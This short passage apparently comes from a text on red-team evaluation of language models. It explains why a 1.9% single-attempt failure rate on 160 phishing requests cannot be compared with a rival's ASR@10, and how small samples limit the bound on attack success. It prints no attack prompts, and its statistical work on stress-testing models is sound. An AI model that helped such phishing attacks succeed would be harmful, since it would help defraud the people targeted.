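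Another tester can compare failure rates directly by sending the same 160 requests once each to a different model, with the same settings and grading rule. Nobody can compare the 1.9% with a rival's ASR@10, because 157 of the requests got only one reply. To measure ASR@10 with the same budget, the tester would have to send 20 requests ten times each. Even if none of the 20 got a harmful reply, the ASR@10 for phishing requests in general could still be as high as 14%.
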